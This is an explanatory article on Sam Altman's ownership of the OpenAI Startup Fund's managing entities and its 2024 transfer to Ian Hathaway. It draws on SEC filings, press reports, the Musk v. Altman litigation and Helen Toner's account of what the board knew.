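# Sam Altman's ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund and its transfer in 2024

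## What was the OpenAI Startup Fund, and in what sense did Altman own it?

The OpenAI Startup Fund is a venture capital fund, which uses investors' money to buy shares in young companies working with artificial intelligence. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced the fund in May 2021 and provided its name, staff and early access to OpenAI's models. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, owned the fund, not OpenAI itself, until Ian Hathaway, a partner in the fund, took over in March 2024. OpenAI has called Altman's ownership a temporary arrangement in which he had no financial interest. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, has said that Altman never told the board that he owned the fund.

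How much this matters depends on what Altman owned, and "the fund" is a loose name for three legal entities with quite different roles.

OpenAI was unusual in these years because a nonprofit controlled its profit-making business. Its founders set up the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., in 2015 and later added the business, with a cap on what investors could earn. The nonprofit's board of directors could dismiss the business's chief executive, as it did with Altman for a few days in November 2023. For most of the period, Altman both ran the business and had a seat on the board that supervised him. The nonprofit also listed him as its principal officer on its *Form 990* for 2022, the yearly return that a US charity files with the tax authorities. He has repeatedly said that he held no shares in OpenAI.

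The nonprofit controlled the business through a small company it owned, OpenAI GP LLC, which had the legal power to manage the business even though outside investors had supplied most of the money. The fund was set up the same way, except that Altman owned the managing company, where one would expect OpenAI to own it.

### How money moves through a venture fund

In a venture fund, the limited partners supply the money and the general partner decides how to invest it. The limited partners are typically university endowments, pension funds, companies and wealthy individuals. The general partner also runs the fund and legally acts on its behalf. A separate management company employs the staff and advises the fund, usually for a yearly fee.

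The example below uses Descript, which makes audio and video editing software. The fund led its $50 million funding round in November 2022, according to *Descript Raises $50 Million Series C Led by OpenAI Startup Fund* (2022), a notice from Goodwin, the law firm that advised the fund on the deal. The steps are typical of a venture fund, and the sums for the limited partner are invented.

1. An endowment signs the partnership agreement and commits $10 million to a fund of $175 million. It hands over little or nothing at this point. This is the one big decision the endowment gets to make.
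2. The management company's staff look for startups, settle on Descript, examine its business and negotiate a price. They can recommend the deal but cannot bind the fund to it.
3. The general partner approves the deal and signs the contract in the fund's name.
4. The general partner then calls in the cash. If the fund is putting in $17.5 million, a tenth of its size, the endowment owes a tenth of its commitment, $1 million.
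5. Descript issues shares to the fund. The endowment never holds a Descript share; it holds an interest in the partnership that does.
6. For as long as the fund keeps the shares, the general partner votes them, and it decides when to sell. The proceeds go to the limited partners, usually after those who run the fund have taken a cut of the profit, the carried interest.

Limited partners accept this because they can lose only the money they committed. Nongaap's *OpenAI Startup Fund*, a detailed newsletter analysis of the fund's corporate filings, points out that the general partner is liable for the fund's debts and lawsuits. The general partner is nearly always a limited liability company, so the person behind it is shielded too.

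So a person who controls the general partner controls everything from step 3 onwards, and need not have put in a dollar.

### The fund that OpenAI announced

At the launch, OpenAI presented the fund as its own project. VentureBeat described a $100 million fund "managed by OpenAI", with money from Microsoft and other partners. Altman said it would make "big, early bets" on a few companies, probably no more than ten. He also said it was not a typical corporate venture fund, though AI Business' *OpenAI launches $100m fund for startups with "big AI ideas"* (2021) commented that it sounded typical enough. Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024) later reported that Altman had once called it a "corporate venture fund". If Axios meant this remark, it left out his qualifier that the fund was not a typical one.

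The fund's stated purpose hardly changed over the next two years. On its web page as of October 2022, *Investing in startups with big ideas about AI*, OpenAI said it wanted to invest in a small number of early-stage startups in fields such as health care, climate change and education. The startups would also get early access to future OpenAI systems and credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI also stood to benefit. Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive, told Tech Brew (2022) that the team was thinking about which applications "we really don't understand super well today".

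All of the fund's money came from outside investors. Microsoft is the investor that OpenAI named. Fortune (2023) found from public filings and other documents that the University of Michigan's $17.9 billion endowment had invested in the fund, as well as directly in OpenAI. According to VC Beast's *OpenAI Startup Fund*, a database entry drawn from the fund's filings, the fund first sold interests to investors in October 2021 and had raised $175.25 million by May 2023, against a target of $150 million. The October sale explains why some accounts, including Axios', date the launch to late 2021 rather than May 2021.

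Tech Brew reported that the fund agreed in October 2022 to lead the Descript round, and in November led rounds of $23.5 million for Mem, a note-taking app, and $5 million for Harvey, which builds AI tools for lawyers. By the end of the year the fund had also opened an accelerator, Converge, which invested $1 million in each chosen startup in exchange for equity and ran a five-week programme of workshops. The Information counted at least 16 companies in the portfolio around this time, so the fund had already exceeded its limit of ten.

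Both outlets wrote that OpenAI had made these investments, though legally it had made none of them. Their wording was natural, because the fund carried OpenAI's name and, by the company's own description, members of its leadership and technical staff helped manage it. OpenAI's people talked that way too. The Information reported that OpenAI representatives sounded out venture capitalists when looking for an experienced investor to run a second, much larger fund.

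### What an ordinary corporate fund looks like

A parent company normally owns its venture arm, puts up the money and employs the person in charge. Microsoft, for example, founded M12 in 2016 under the name Microsoft Ventures, and according to Fortune (2024), M12's head, Michelle Gonzalez, is a Microsoft corporate vice president. If the head of a venture arm leaves or falls out with the board, the parent appoints someone else and still owns the portfolio.

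The OpenAI Startup Fund differed from a typical corporate fund in two ways. Its money came from outside limited partners, which Axios calls unusual for a corporate fund but not unique. TechCrunch's survey of the portfolio, *OpenAI’s startup empire*, likewise contrasts OpenAI with the many large technology companies that invest their own cash in startups. More unusually, neither OpenAI nor its nonprofit owned the entities that ran the fund.

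OpenAI neither owned the fund's general partner nor invested as a limited partner, so it had no formal place in the structure unless some unpublished agreement gave it rights. Owning the general partner would have let OpenAI make the fund's decisions, even without investing. Being a limited partner would have given it a contract, regular reports and a share of the returns. OpenAI did have a good deal of practical influence, since a fund with its name on it would be worth much less without its staff and early models, but that influence did not determine who could sign for the fund.

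A later, undated version of the OpenAI Startup Fund's web page gave the fund's size as $175 million and added that "OpenAI itself is not an investor". It omitted the earlier phrase about OpenAI's leadership and technical staff helping to manage the fund. Neither version mentioned who owned the fund.

### Three entities and one name

The legal structure was standard. Ithildin's *OpenAI Startup Fund SPVs*, an anonymous compilation of corporate records, lists all three entities as formed in Delaware in July 2021. If that is right, the fund that OpenAI was said to manage at the launch in May did not yet legally exist.

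| Entity | What it did | Altman's position before 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Startup Fund Management, LLC | Management company; the investment adviser on file with the SEC | Owner |
| OpenAI Startup Fund GP I, L.L.C. | General partner; made the decisions and signed for the fund | Manager |
| OpenAI Startup Fund I, L.P. | Held the limited partners' money and the startups' shares | No money invested, according to OpenAI |

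The manager of a limited liability company acts for it but need not own it. The evidence that Altman owned the general partner as well as managing it comes mainly from Axios and from OpenAI's reply to Axios, in which a spokesperson said the easiest way to get started had been "to put it in Sam's name". OpenAI has not disputed that he owned it.

Altman controlled the general partner, but he did not pick every startup. Hathaway had been a partner since 2021 and led the investments in Harvey and in Speak, a language-learning app, according to Quartz. Hathaway's authority came from the general partner, which Altman managed.

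One stray filing with California's business registry, dated April 3, 2023, replaced the general partner's manager with Vespers Inc., a company formed that same day. Nongaap suspects that Vespers was a front company set up to hide transactions from OpenAI's board, but the details it collects fit a bogus filing by an outsider at least as well. Vespers soon gave an apartment in an affordable-housing block as its address, its directors' names look like one man's aliases, and, as Nongaap itself notes, many states do not fully check whether the signers of such filings are genuine. Nongaap's analysis shows no money or decisions passing through Vespers. Seven weeks after the filing, the fund told the SEC that Altman was the manager.

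### What the fund told the SEC, and the figure of 75%

Two kinds of federal filing bear on the ownership, and they cover different ground.

A Form D is a short notice that a private fundraising has taken place. It gives the size of the offering, the amount sold, the number of investors and the "related persons", meaning executives, directors and promoters. The fund's original Form D, from 2021, listed Altman as the only related person. The amended version of May 24, 2023 listed $175 million from 14 investors and gave Altman's role as "Manager of the General Partner". Anyone who looked up either form could see that Altman ran the fund, but not who owned it, because a Form D has no field for ownership.

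On Form ADV, an investment adviser must list its own owners and describe each fund it advises. The adviser here was the management company, on file with the SEC since December 20, 2021, according to FINTRX's *OPENAI STARTUP FUND MANAGEMENT, LLC*, a profile in a commercial database.

The most quoted figure for Altman's ownership probably comes from *OpenAI’s $86 billion valuation isn’t even part of Sam Altman’s fortune* (Massa and Galpotthawela, 2024), which reported that regulatory filings showed him owning "more than 75% of the fund". Taken literally, that would give him about $131 million of the $175 million pool. It would also be hard to reconcile with the rest of the same sentence, in which OpenAI spokesperson Steve Sharpe said that Altman had invested none of his own money and would not profit from the fund's gains.

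The layout of the form suggests a simpler reading, that the figure describes a stake in the fund's adviser, OpenAI Startup Fund Management, LLC. Advisers report their owners' stakes in bands, the highest of which is "75% or more". They report how much of a fund they and their associates hold in a different part of the form, as a single percentage. "More than 75%" looks very much like the top band for owners of the adviser. That band includes 100%, so Altman may have been the only owner. This reading is an inference from how the form works, but it fits both the number and Sharpe's statement, while the literal reading fits only the number.

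Someone with 75% of the pool would own three quarters of the fund's shares in Descript, Harvey and its other companies, and would grow richer as those companies did, but someone with 75% of the adviser owns most of a small firm that employs a few people and collects whatever fees the fund has agreed to pay. Any share of the investment profits would have to come from a separate carried interest agreement, and neither form shows who was entitled to that.

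Nongaap noticed that the Form ADV gave the fund 742 beneficial owners as of March 2023, while the Form D listed 14 investors two months later. The discrepancy remains unexplained. One of the 14 could have been a pooled vehicle with hundreds of members. But according to Ithildin, the fund relied on section 3(c)(1), a legal exemption that normally allows no more than 100 beneficial owners, so a clerical error is also possible. Either way, the discrepancy is about whose money the limited partners invested, and Altman's control did not depend on that money.

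## How did the ownership become public, and how did it end?

Altman's ownership was probably on the public record from December 2021, when the management company first filed Form ADV with the SEC. But few people read these forms, and the press kept describing the fund as OpenAI's.

### The first news reports

In early 2024, Jessica Lessin, founder of the subscription technology news site The Information, wrote there that Altman was "still the main owner of the OpenAI venture fund." She credited the site with breaking the news but gave no date for its first report. A reporter could conclude little more than "main owner" from Form ADV's "75% or more" ownership band.

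That first report was most likely *Sam Altman's Tangle of Investments*, by Natasha Mascarenhas, which The Information published on July 12, 2023. Mascarenhas contrasted Altman's lack of shares in OpenAI with his many investments in other companies. The Information put their number at around 400, many of them made through Hydrazine Capital, a venture firm he founded, and Apollo Projects, a fund he launched with his brothers. His ownership of a fund that carried his employer's name would have fit the article's subject. The timing also fits, since OpenAI later said that a journalist had asked about the fund's California records in July 2023.

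The other candidate is Kate Clark's article in The Information, apparently from the second quarter of 2023, about OpenAI's search for an investor to run the fund. If either guess is right, the ownership had been reported months before the board dismissed Altman in November 2023.

Axios reported on Altman's ownership of the fund on February 15, 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had wanted to start the fund quickly, that putting it in Altman's name was the easiest way to do so given the company's structure, and that the company had "always intended for this to be temporary".

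This explanation is plausible for 2021. Registering a Delaware company takes much the same paperwork whoever owns it, so if it would have been slower for OpenAI to own the fund, the delay would presumably have come from getting approval inside an organisation where a nonprofit board oversaw the business. OpenAI did not say which part of its structure was the obstacle. The explanation is much weaker for the years that followed. Axios remarked that the "temporary" arrangement had lasted well over a year, and if the three entities date from July 2021, it had lasted more than two and a half. The fund had long since raised its money and made its first investments, so speed was no longer a reason to leave the ownership unchanged.

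Axios also asked whether Altman could have kept the fund if he had stayed fired in November 2023, and whether any contract would have prevented it. OpenAI did not answer the question about a contract. Without one, Altman would still have owned the companies that ran the fund after his dismissal as chief executive, because his ownership did not depend on his job.

OpenAI told Axios that it might need to re-examine its governance, and that this should come before any change to the fund, but that the priority was "to establish a new board first". It then had only a small interim board, formed in the deal that brought Altman back. Lessin complained in her newsletter that the promised new board had not appeared, while Altman was raising billions of dollars for a chip venture. On March 8, 2024, OpenAI announced three new directors and Altman's own return to the board. The change to the fund followed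 within three weeks.

### The false filings in California

On March 28, 2024, just before that change became public, Nongaap published its analysis of the California filing that had named Vespers Inc. as the general partner's manager. Two days later, Darius Rafieyan (2024) followed it up in Business Insider with a response from OpenAI, which said that the man named as manager did not exist and that the documents were "fabricated", but did not elaborate.

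According to *A seemingly fake person was running OpenAI's $175 million startup fund* (2024), Best of AI's summary of the Business Insider article, OpenAI spokesperson Madhav Dutt said that OpenAI had not known about the filing until a journalist pointed it out in July 2023. OpenAI made its own filing in August but never reported the false one to any authority. The company that owns the affordable-housing block said it knew of no business run from the building.

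According to the records Nongaap sets out, the filing of April 3, 2023 named Vespers as manager and moved the general partner's address from OpenAI's office in San Francisco to one in Irvine, in southern California. It also made an OpenAI executive the general partner's agent for receiving legal documents, at the Irvine address. On May 2, Vespers described its business as "Assistive Intelligence Services". On August 16, a new filing restored the San Francisco address and removed Vespers.

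Nongaap takes the executive's name as a sign that the fund and Vespers were working together, but an outsider could equally have copied the name from an earlier filing. The dates fit OpenAI's account quite well, since the correction came within about six weeks of the journalist's call. If the fund had appointed Vespers deliberately and was finished with it by May, as Nongaap supposes, it is hard to see why the fund would have left the evidence on a public register all summer.

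The April filing also probably did not transfer any power. The general partner is a Delaware company, and its owners appoint its manager under their own agreement. California keeps a record of the company because it does business there, and a false entry in that record does not remove the real manager. But a bank or startup that checked the record might have dealt with the wrong person.

Nongaap's front-company theory is speculation. It supposes that the fund may have held shares in OpenAI itself and needed a way to move them unseen. As support it offers several oddities:

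- Another company, Aestas Management, began raising about $500 million for a sale of OpenAI employees' shares on April 10, a week after the Vespers filing.
- The management company's retirement plan had five members and $31,985 in assets, yet reported a fidelity bond, which is insurance against theft from the plan, of $441 million.
- A class action filed against OpenAI in June 2023 alleged that people who took part in the fund had obtained a stake in OpenAI.

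None of this shows that a share changed hands. The retirement plan's figure is so far out of proportion that a typing error seems the best explanation. The lawsuit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the plaintiffs' lawyers made the allegation only "upon information and belief", a phrase used for claims that cannot yet be proved. In the same passage they alleged that the fund had provided the initial funding for OpenAI's business, although that business dates from 2019, two years before the fund existed. Nongaap accepts that Altman may have known nothing of any fake identities, and ends by asking whether its whole theory is a hallucination.

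Knowingly filing a false document with a public office is a felony in California, and someone had apparently done this to a fund with $175 million of other people's money. It remains odd that OpenAI did nothing beyond correcting the register. It may have decided that the correction was enough, but it has not explained why it stopped there.

### The transfer to Ian Hathaway

On April 1, 2024, Axios reporter Dan Primack broke the news of the transfer in *Sam Altman no longer controls the OpenAI Startup Fund*. He reported that a new SEC filing showed Hathaway was now in charge. The same day, Reuters published *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (Hu, 2024), which dated the filing to March 29 and reported that Altman no longer owned or controlled the fund.

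The March 29 filing came a day after Nongaap's newsletter, probably by coincidence. It gave the fund's gross asset value, which is reported on Form ADV but not on Form D. Advisers must update Form ADV within 90 days of the end of their financial year, which for most firms means by the end of March, and the fund's count of beneficial owners from the year before was dated March 30, 2023. So the March 29 filing looks like a routine annual update. The transfer itself could have happened at any point in the preceding weeks, though it is unlikely to have happened before mid-February, when OpenAI was still telling Axios that any change was yet to come.

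OpenAI owned neither of the companies that Altman gave up, so the change in ownership needed his agreement unless a private contract obliged him to give them up. TechCrunch's *OpenAI Startup Fund raises $44M in its largest SPV yet* (2024) reported that Altman "gave up legal control". This was more exact than Reuters' headline, which reported that OpenAI had removed his ownership, and Quartz's similar wording.

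The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund* reports that Hathaway had co-managed the fund since 2021. He had also spent four years at the venture firm Haystack, according to Exa's *OpenAI Startup Fund Executives* (2026), a directory that software compiles from the web. Besides his investments in Harvey and Speak, OpenAI credited him with running the accelerator and leading the deals for Cursor, an AI coding tool, and Ambience Healthcare, according to Inquirer Business' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024), a reprint of the Reuters report.

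The appointee was less established than the investor OpenAI had been looking for in 2023. Clark had predicted that OpenAI would have difficulty hiring from a firm such as Sequoia Capital or Andreessen Horowitz, because partners there are reluctant to leave before their existing funds pay out. She expected Altman to turn to an investor he already knew, perhaps someone from Y Combinator, the startup accelerator he used to run.

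Very little changed on paper for the startups and the limited partners. The fund kept its shares in the startups, and the limited partners kept their interests in the fund. The general partner's power over deals and shares changed hands.

The fund was larger by then than in 2021. Primack reported a gross asset value of more than $325 million, against total commitments of $175 million. Gross asset value is an estimate of what a fund's holdings are worth before subtracting its debts, and on Form ADV it also includes money that investors have promised but not yet paid in. The roughly $150 million above the commitments was therefore mostly a paper gain on startup shares, which the fund could not easily have sold.

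In its statement on the transfer, as reprinted by Quartz, OpenAI called the original arrangement temporary, repeated that it had involved "no personal investment or financial interest from Sam", and said the change "provides further clarity".

OpenAI did not say whether Hathaway paid anything, or whether the limited partners had to consent, as partnership agreements often require when control of a general partner changes. It also did not say plainly that Hathaway became the owner. News reports described "control" or "management" passing to him, neither of which has to mean ownership. He might hold the title outright, or under an agreement that lets OpenAI replace him. OpenAI might also have taken a share of the ownership, but no report from the time mentions one. If Hathaway simply took Altman's place as owner, the fund still belonged to an individual, and Axios' question about what happens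 when that individual leaves OpenAI would apply to him as well.

### The fund since April 2024

Hathaway's first visible activity was raising money through special-purpose vehicles (SPVs). An SPV is a separate partnership that a venture firm sets up beside its main fund, often to buy shares in a single company. It is useful when the main fund has spent most of its money or when a deal is too big for it.

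The first of these SPVs raised $10 million in February 2024, while Altman was still the owner. A second raised $15 million that April from two investors, whom the SEC filing did not name, according to *OpenAI Startup Fund Raises $15M* (2024). VCPost's *OpenAI Startup Fund Secures Additional $5 Million in Latest Funding Round* (2024) reported another $5 million in May, also from two investors. The fifth and largest SPV had raised more than $44 million by December.

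Best of AI's *OpenAI Startup Fund raises $44M in its largest SPV yet* (2024), a summary of the TechCrunch article, puts the year's total at $114.2 million across the five vehicles, which leaves about $40 million for the one not listed here. That total was nearly two thirds the size of the original fund, and all but the first $10 million arrived after reports of the transfer to Hathaway. According to the same summary, the money was meant to back both existing portfolio companies and new investments.

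Hathaway still runs the fund. On December 1, 2026, Exa listed him as manager of the management company but gave no owner. Everything Startups' *OpenAI Startup Fund* (2026), an investor directory, describes him as a partner who took over leadership from Altman in 2024 and lists an OpenAI email address for him. The address suggests that he works for OpenAI or closely with it, but it is poor evidence of ownership.

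According to the same directory, OpenAI was said in August 2026 to have a second fund of $400 million, more than twice the size of the first, and to be looking for an experienced venture capitalist to lead it. OpenAI is reportedly the only investor. These details are provisional because the directory does not identify the original report. If they are right, the second fund is financed the way corporate funds usually are, though the directory does not list the owner of the new general partner.

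## Did Altman stand to gain money or power from owning the fund?

People usually own a venture fund's general partner to make money. OpenAI has said that Altman made no money from owning this one, but its statements are much less clear about what he could have gained from control alone.

### The usual ways to be paid

| Payment | How it normally works | OpenAI's position on Altman |
|---|---|---|
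| Management fee | The limited partners pay the management company around 2% of their commitments a year. The owner keeps whatever is left after salaries and other costs. | He would get no financial benefit from the fund |
| Carried interest | The general partner, or people it chooses, takes around 20% of the profit. | He would not profit from the fund's gains |
| Return on own capital | Those who run the fund invest some of their own money and earn what other investors earn. | He invested none of his own money |

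The answers in the last column come from OpenAI spokesperson Steve Sharpe, as Massa and Galpotthawela reported in March 2024, while Altman still owned the fund. Together, his answers rule out all three kinds of payment.

Private contracts would show whether Sharpe was right. The fund's partnership agreement would set the fee and carried interest, and the internal agreements of the general partner and management company would determine who received them. By default, a company's sole owner is entitled to its profits. So if Altman was the sole owner and Sharpe was right, either the fund paid no fee and no carried interest, or a contract or waiver sent the money elsewhere. Neither Sharpe's statement, as Massa and Galpotthawela report it, nor OpenAI's reply to Axios cited such a document.

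If the fund did pay carried interest, somebody other than Altman was entitled to it. Hathaway is an obvious candidate, since partners who lead deals usually get a share. OpenAI is another, and it could have been entitled to part of the profits and still truthfully written that it was "not an investor" in the fund.

### A hypothetical example

Suppose the fund charged the customary 2% fee and 20% carried interest. These are illustrative terms, not the fund's known ones.

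- **Fee:** 2% of $175 million in commitments is $3.5 million a year. Over the roughly two and a half years from the first sale of interests to the transfer, that comes to about $8.75 million, though much of it would have gone on staff and lawyers.
- **Carried interest:** 20% of a $150 million gain is $30 million. The limited partners would keep the other $120 million.

The $150 million is the difference between the fund's reported gross assets, more than $325 million, and its commitments. It does not show that the fund had profits to share out. If the fund had borrowed $20 million to buy shares before calling in its investors' money, its gross assets would have risen by $20 million without any gain. Carried interest is also normally due only when a fund sells its shares. Many funds must first return everything the limited partners have paid in, so even one very profitable sale might have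 produced no carried interest.

Even $30 million in carried interest would have been a small sum for Altman, perhaps 1.5% of his wealth. Massa and Galpotthawela put his wealth at $2 billion or more, including $1.2 billion in Hydrazine's funds and $434 million in Apollo Projects' funds. Giving up the carried interest would also have spared him an awkward conflict with his job at OpenAI.

OpenAI's denial is probably true. It is specific, and the fund's 14 investors would normally have copies of the partnership agreement, so a false statement about the fee or the carried interest would have been risky. One investor is a public university that has already released investment records under freedom-of-information law. Still, the denial comes from a company with an interest in the answer, and limited partners may never see the internal agreements that divide up the money.

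### What Altman could decide without OpenAI's board

Altman owned the fund's general partner, so he could choose its manager, and he held that role himself. This gave him the final say over the fund's deals and shares. He also owned the management company, so he could hire and dismiss the fund's staff, including Hathaway. He didn't need a vote of the nonprofit board for any of this, unless a private agreement required one.

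Altman's control over the fund had limits. A general partner owes legal duties to its limited partners, and partnership agreements usually restrict what a fund may buy. The fund also depended on OpenAI's name and models, but this was a weaker limit because Altman ran OpenAI too. If a portfolio startup wanted better access to a model than OpenAI would normally give, he had authority on both sides of the deal.

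If Altman had not been reinstated after his dismissal in November 2023, he could probably have kept the fund, at least at first. The board had no power over companies he owned personally, and OpenAI did not tell Axios whether any contract required him to hand them over.

The limited partners might have had more power than OpenAI. Many partnership agreements let investors remove a general partner, or stop new investments if a named person leaves. The limited partners probably would not have used such a right against Altman, because Microsoft, the only investor OpenAI has named, supported him. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Shivon Zilis, a director of the nonprofit until March 2023, later sued Altman and the company. According to their *Verified First Amended Complaint* (Musk and Zilis, 2024), Microsoft hired Altman to lead a new AI research lab within days of his dismissal. He might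 therefore have run the OpenAI Startup Fund as a Microsoft employee.

If Altman had left OpenAI while still owning the fund, OpenAI could have made it much less useful to him by withdrawing its staff and early access, and could probably have demanded that he stop using its name. New startups would then have had little reason to choose this fund over any other. But Altman would still have controlled the fund's existing shares in companies such as Harvey and Descript, and perhaps any money investors had promised but not yet paid in. OpenAI would probably have ended up in a dispute with its former chief executive over startups chosen partly because their work was close to its own products.

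### Influence and investors

Running a fund can bring benefits that don't appear in its accounts. Founders who take its money have a reason to stay on good terms with the person who controls it. That person also sees which young companies are doing well, often before other investors do. This information would have been valuable to Altman, who was investing on his own account through Hydrazine and Apollo Projects. But he would have had some of these advantages anyway as chief executive of OpenAI, so it is hard to say how much the fund added.

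One of the fund's investors, the University of Michigan's endowment, also backed OpenAI and Altman's private investment vehicles. *Sam Altman quietly got $75M from the University of Michigan* (Mathews, 2023) reports that the endowment had put $105 million into Hydrazine's second fund, $75 million into its fourth, which opened in March 2023, and $18.7 million into Apollo Projects. The total of $198.7 million was more than the OpenAI Startup Fund had raised from all its investors.

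The two Hydrazine investments were among the largest the endowment had ever made in a venture fund. By comparison, the endowment put $62 million into a General Catalyst fund of nearly $1.4 billion. Dan Feder, a senior managing director of investments at the endowment, told Mathews that Hydrazine's fourth fund was small and that Michigan was its only outside investor. He described the relationship with Altman as longstanding.

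None of this shows that Altman used OpenAI's fund to attract money to his own. Mathews gives no date for the $105 million cheque. If it came before the OpenAI fund started raising money in 2021, Altman may instead have brought an investor he already knew to OpenAI. But in either case he dealt with the endowment in two roles, as the owner of a fund with OpenAI's name on it and as the head of a private firm, and the endowment had good reason to want to please him in both.

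OpenAI told Mathews that Altman was fully focused on his job and "spends only a small fraction of his time investing". It added that he was open with the board about his occasional investments and followed a process for managing conflicts of interest. The reply did not mention the fund.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk filed his lawsuit in federal court in August 2024. Zilis and xAI, Musk's AI company, joined the suit in November, when the complaint grew to 26 claims. The plaintiffs' main argument was that Altman and others had turned a charity into a business to enrich themselves. The defendants included the fund's three original entities and eight more set up for its special-purpose vehicles.

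The complaint has little detail about the fund. Musk and Zilis alleged that the fund's entities were part of a network of companies built to profit from the nonprofit's assets, and that Altman had hidden his holdings from the board. Their most direct allegation, made "on information and belief", was that he controls the fund and "stands to personally profit" from its ties to the company. They named no fee, payment or share of profits. They also listed deals or plans involving seven other businesses, including Reddit and the fusion company Helion, but did not allege that the fund had invested in any of them.

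In its answer of April 2025, OpenAI (2025) admitted that the original three entities were formed in July 2021 and that the general partner of the first special-purpose vehicle was formed on December 5, 2023, two weeks after Altman returned as chief executive. So the structure that OpenAI called temporary was still growing. OpenAI denied the allegations of a corporate web and of concealment, and the allegation that Altman controlled the fund and stood to profit.

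That last denial is weaker evidence than it looks, because Musk and Zilis wrote in the present tense in November 2024, months after Altman had given up control. OpenAI could deny the sentence even if he had stood to gain earlier. OpenAI also flatly denied a sentence that called Altman the fund's manager, gave the amount raised as $175.25 million and described Microsoft's stake as significant, though the amount matches the fund's own filings. OpenAI may have been objecting to the word "manager", since Altman managed the general partner and not the partnership itself, but it gave no reason in its answer.

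The claim most relevant to the fund was for self-dealing. As Musk and Zilis described California law, self-dealing required a transaction to which the nonprofit was a party and in which a director had a material financial interest. Both elements looked hard to prove for the fund. The complaint asserted that every entity had a contract with the nonprofit but did not describe the fund's contract, and Altman's control of the fund would not by itself have been a financial interest.

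The court did not decide whether Altman had engaged in self-dealing. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the alleged self-dealing while the case continued. She ruled that neither Musk nor Zilis had standing, the legal right to bring the claim, because neither was still involved in OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). Her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025) dismissed the self-dealing claim in May for the same reason.

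She also dismissed several claims that the for-profit entities had helped Altman and OpenAI wrong Musk. The complaint treated these entities as extensions of OpenAI, and under California law an agent generally cannot be liable for conspiring with the party it acts for. The complaint treated the fund this way too, even though OpenAI had not owned it.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) describes the defendants as including "twenty entities owned and controlled by OpenAI". The total reaches twenty only if it includes all eleven of the fund's entities. Taken literally, the phrase means that OpenAI had become the fund's owner by March 2025. But it appears in the background to the case, and the judge was not ruling on ownership. It also cannot be entirely accurate, because outside investors held the interests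 in the main fund.

In his *Second Amended Complaint*, Musk (2025) dropped the self-dealing claim but kept the fund's entities as defendants. They were still defendants in October, when OpenAI (2025) asked for judgment without a trial on four remaining claims, including breach of charitable trust.

The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026. Gulf News' *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire* (2026) lists the main claims as breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, the allegation that the defendants unfairly kept a benefit at Musk's expense. Both claims concerned what happened to his donations to OpenAI. The judge was to consider remedies in a second stage, according to Fortune (2026).

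On May 18, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims. Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the time limit was three years and that the jury did not rule on the merits. Neither the verdict nor the earlier rulings on self-dealing settled whether Altman had stood to gain from the fund.

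PBS reported that Musk vowed to appeal. He had argued in his 2025 complaint that he could still appeal the claims already dismissed, which would include the self-dealing claim. To revive it, he would first have to persuade a court that he can sue on behalf of a nonprofit whose board he left in 2018, three years before the fund existed.

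## Did Altman keep his ownership from OpenAI's board?

Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher who sat on the nonprofit board until November 2023 and voted to dismiss Altman, has alleged that he did. On the podcast *The TED AI Show* on May 28, 2024, she accused him of withholding information from the directors for years. As one example, she said he had not told them he owned the fund, even though he was "constantly" claiming to be "an independent board member with no financial interest in the company". Fortune (2024) counted this among her most eye-catching allegations.

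Her sentence contains three claims: that Altman owned the fund, that he didn't tell the board, and that he presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. The first is settled, since OpenAI had answered Axios' questions about his ownership three months earlier without disputing it. The evidence for the second is good, but the evidence for the third is much weaker.

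Toner accused Altman of not telling the board that he owned the fund. She also said in the same interview that he had lied to other directors, but that accusation concerned her own place on the board.

### How the directors found out

The fullest account comes from Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed dozens of people for *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Altman. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025) summarizes an extract published in the Journal. According to that summary, a director overheard someone mention the fund at a dinner party in the summer of 2023, and the directors later discovered that Altman personally owned it.

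Summaries of the extract disagree about what was wrong with the fund. According to Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, the director learned that the fund was allegedly not paying out to its intended investors. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says instead that OpenAI's investors would not see any of the fund's profits because Altman owned it. The newsletter's version makes more sense. The fund's profits belonged mainly to its own limited partners, so someone who had invested in OpenAI and expected a share of them would have been disappointed even if no one had cheated them. A two-year-old venture fund also seldom has much profit to pay out.

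The directors knew about the fund because OpenAI had announced it. But they had thought it was part of OpenAI, according to TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*, a summary of a podcast interview with Hagey. That was a natural assumption, since OpenAI was said to manage the fund.

Sworn testimony supports this account. Rude Vulture, a small news site, quotes a witness who said in a deposition that after some "back-and-forth", "we learned that Sam was the owner of the fund". The directors therefore seem to have found out by asking questions, not because Altman volunteered the information. The witness may have been Toner, in which case the testimony puts her claim under oath but doesn't add a second source.

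Toner joined the board in September 2021, when the fund and its companies already existed, so she cannot say first-hand what Altman told the directors when he set them up. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had been on the board since 2018, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had been on it even longer. If Altman had told the board at the time, both should have known, and it would be hard to explain why the ownership came as a surprise two years later. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, later joined Musk in alleging that Altman had hidden his holdings from the board.

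Altman could still have mentioned his ownership of the fund to one or two directors who forgot or never told the others. Minutes and emails from 2021 would be much better evidence than anyone's memory. Toner's second claim is probably true, though, based on the public evidence.

### The explanations the directors received

According to TBPN Digest, OpenAI executives first told the directors that Altman's ownership was a temporary tax measure. Later they said it had been faster to set the fund up that way. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post about the same extract, *OpenAI #12*, mentions only the tax explanation. The directors also heard that Altman did not benefit from the fund.

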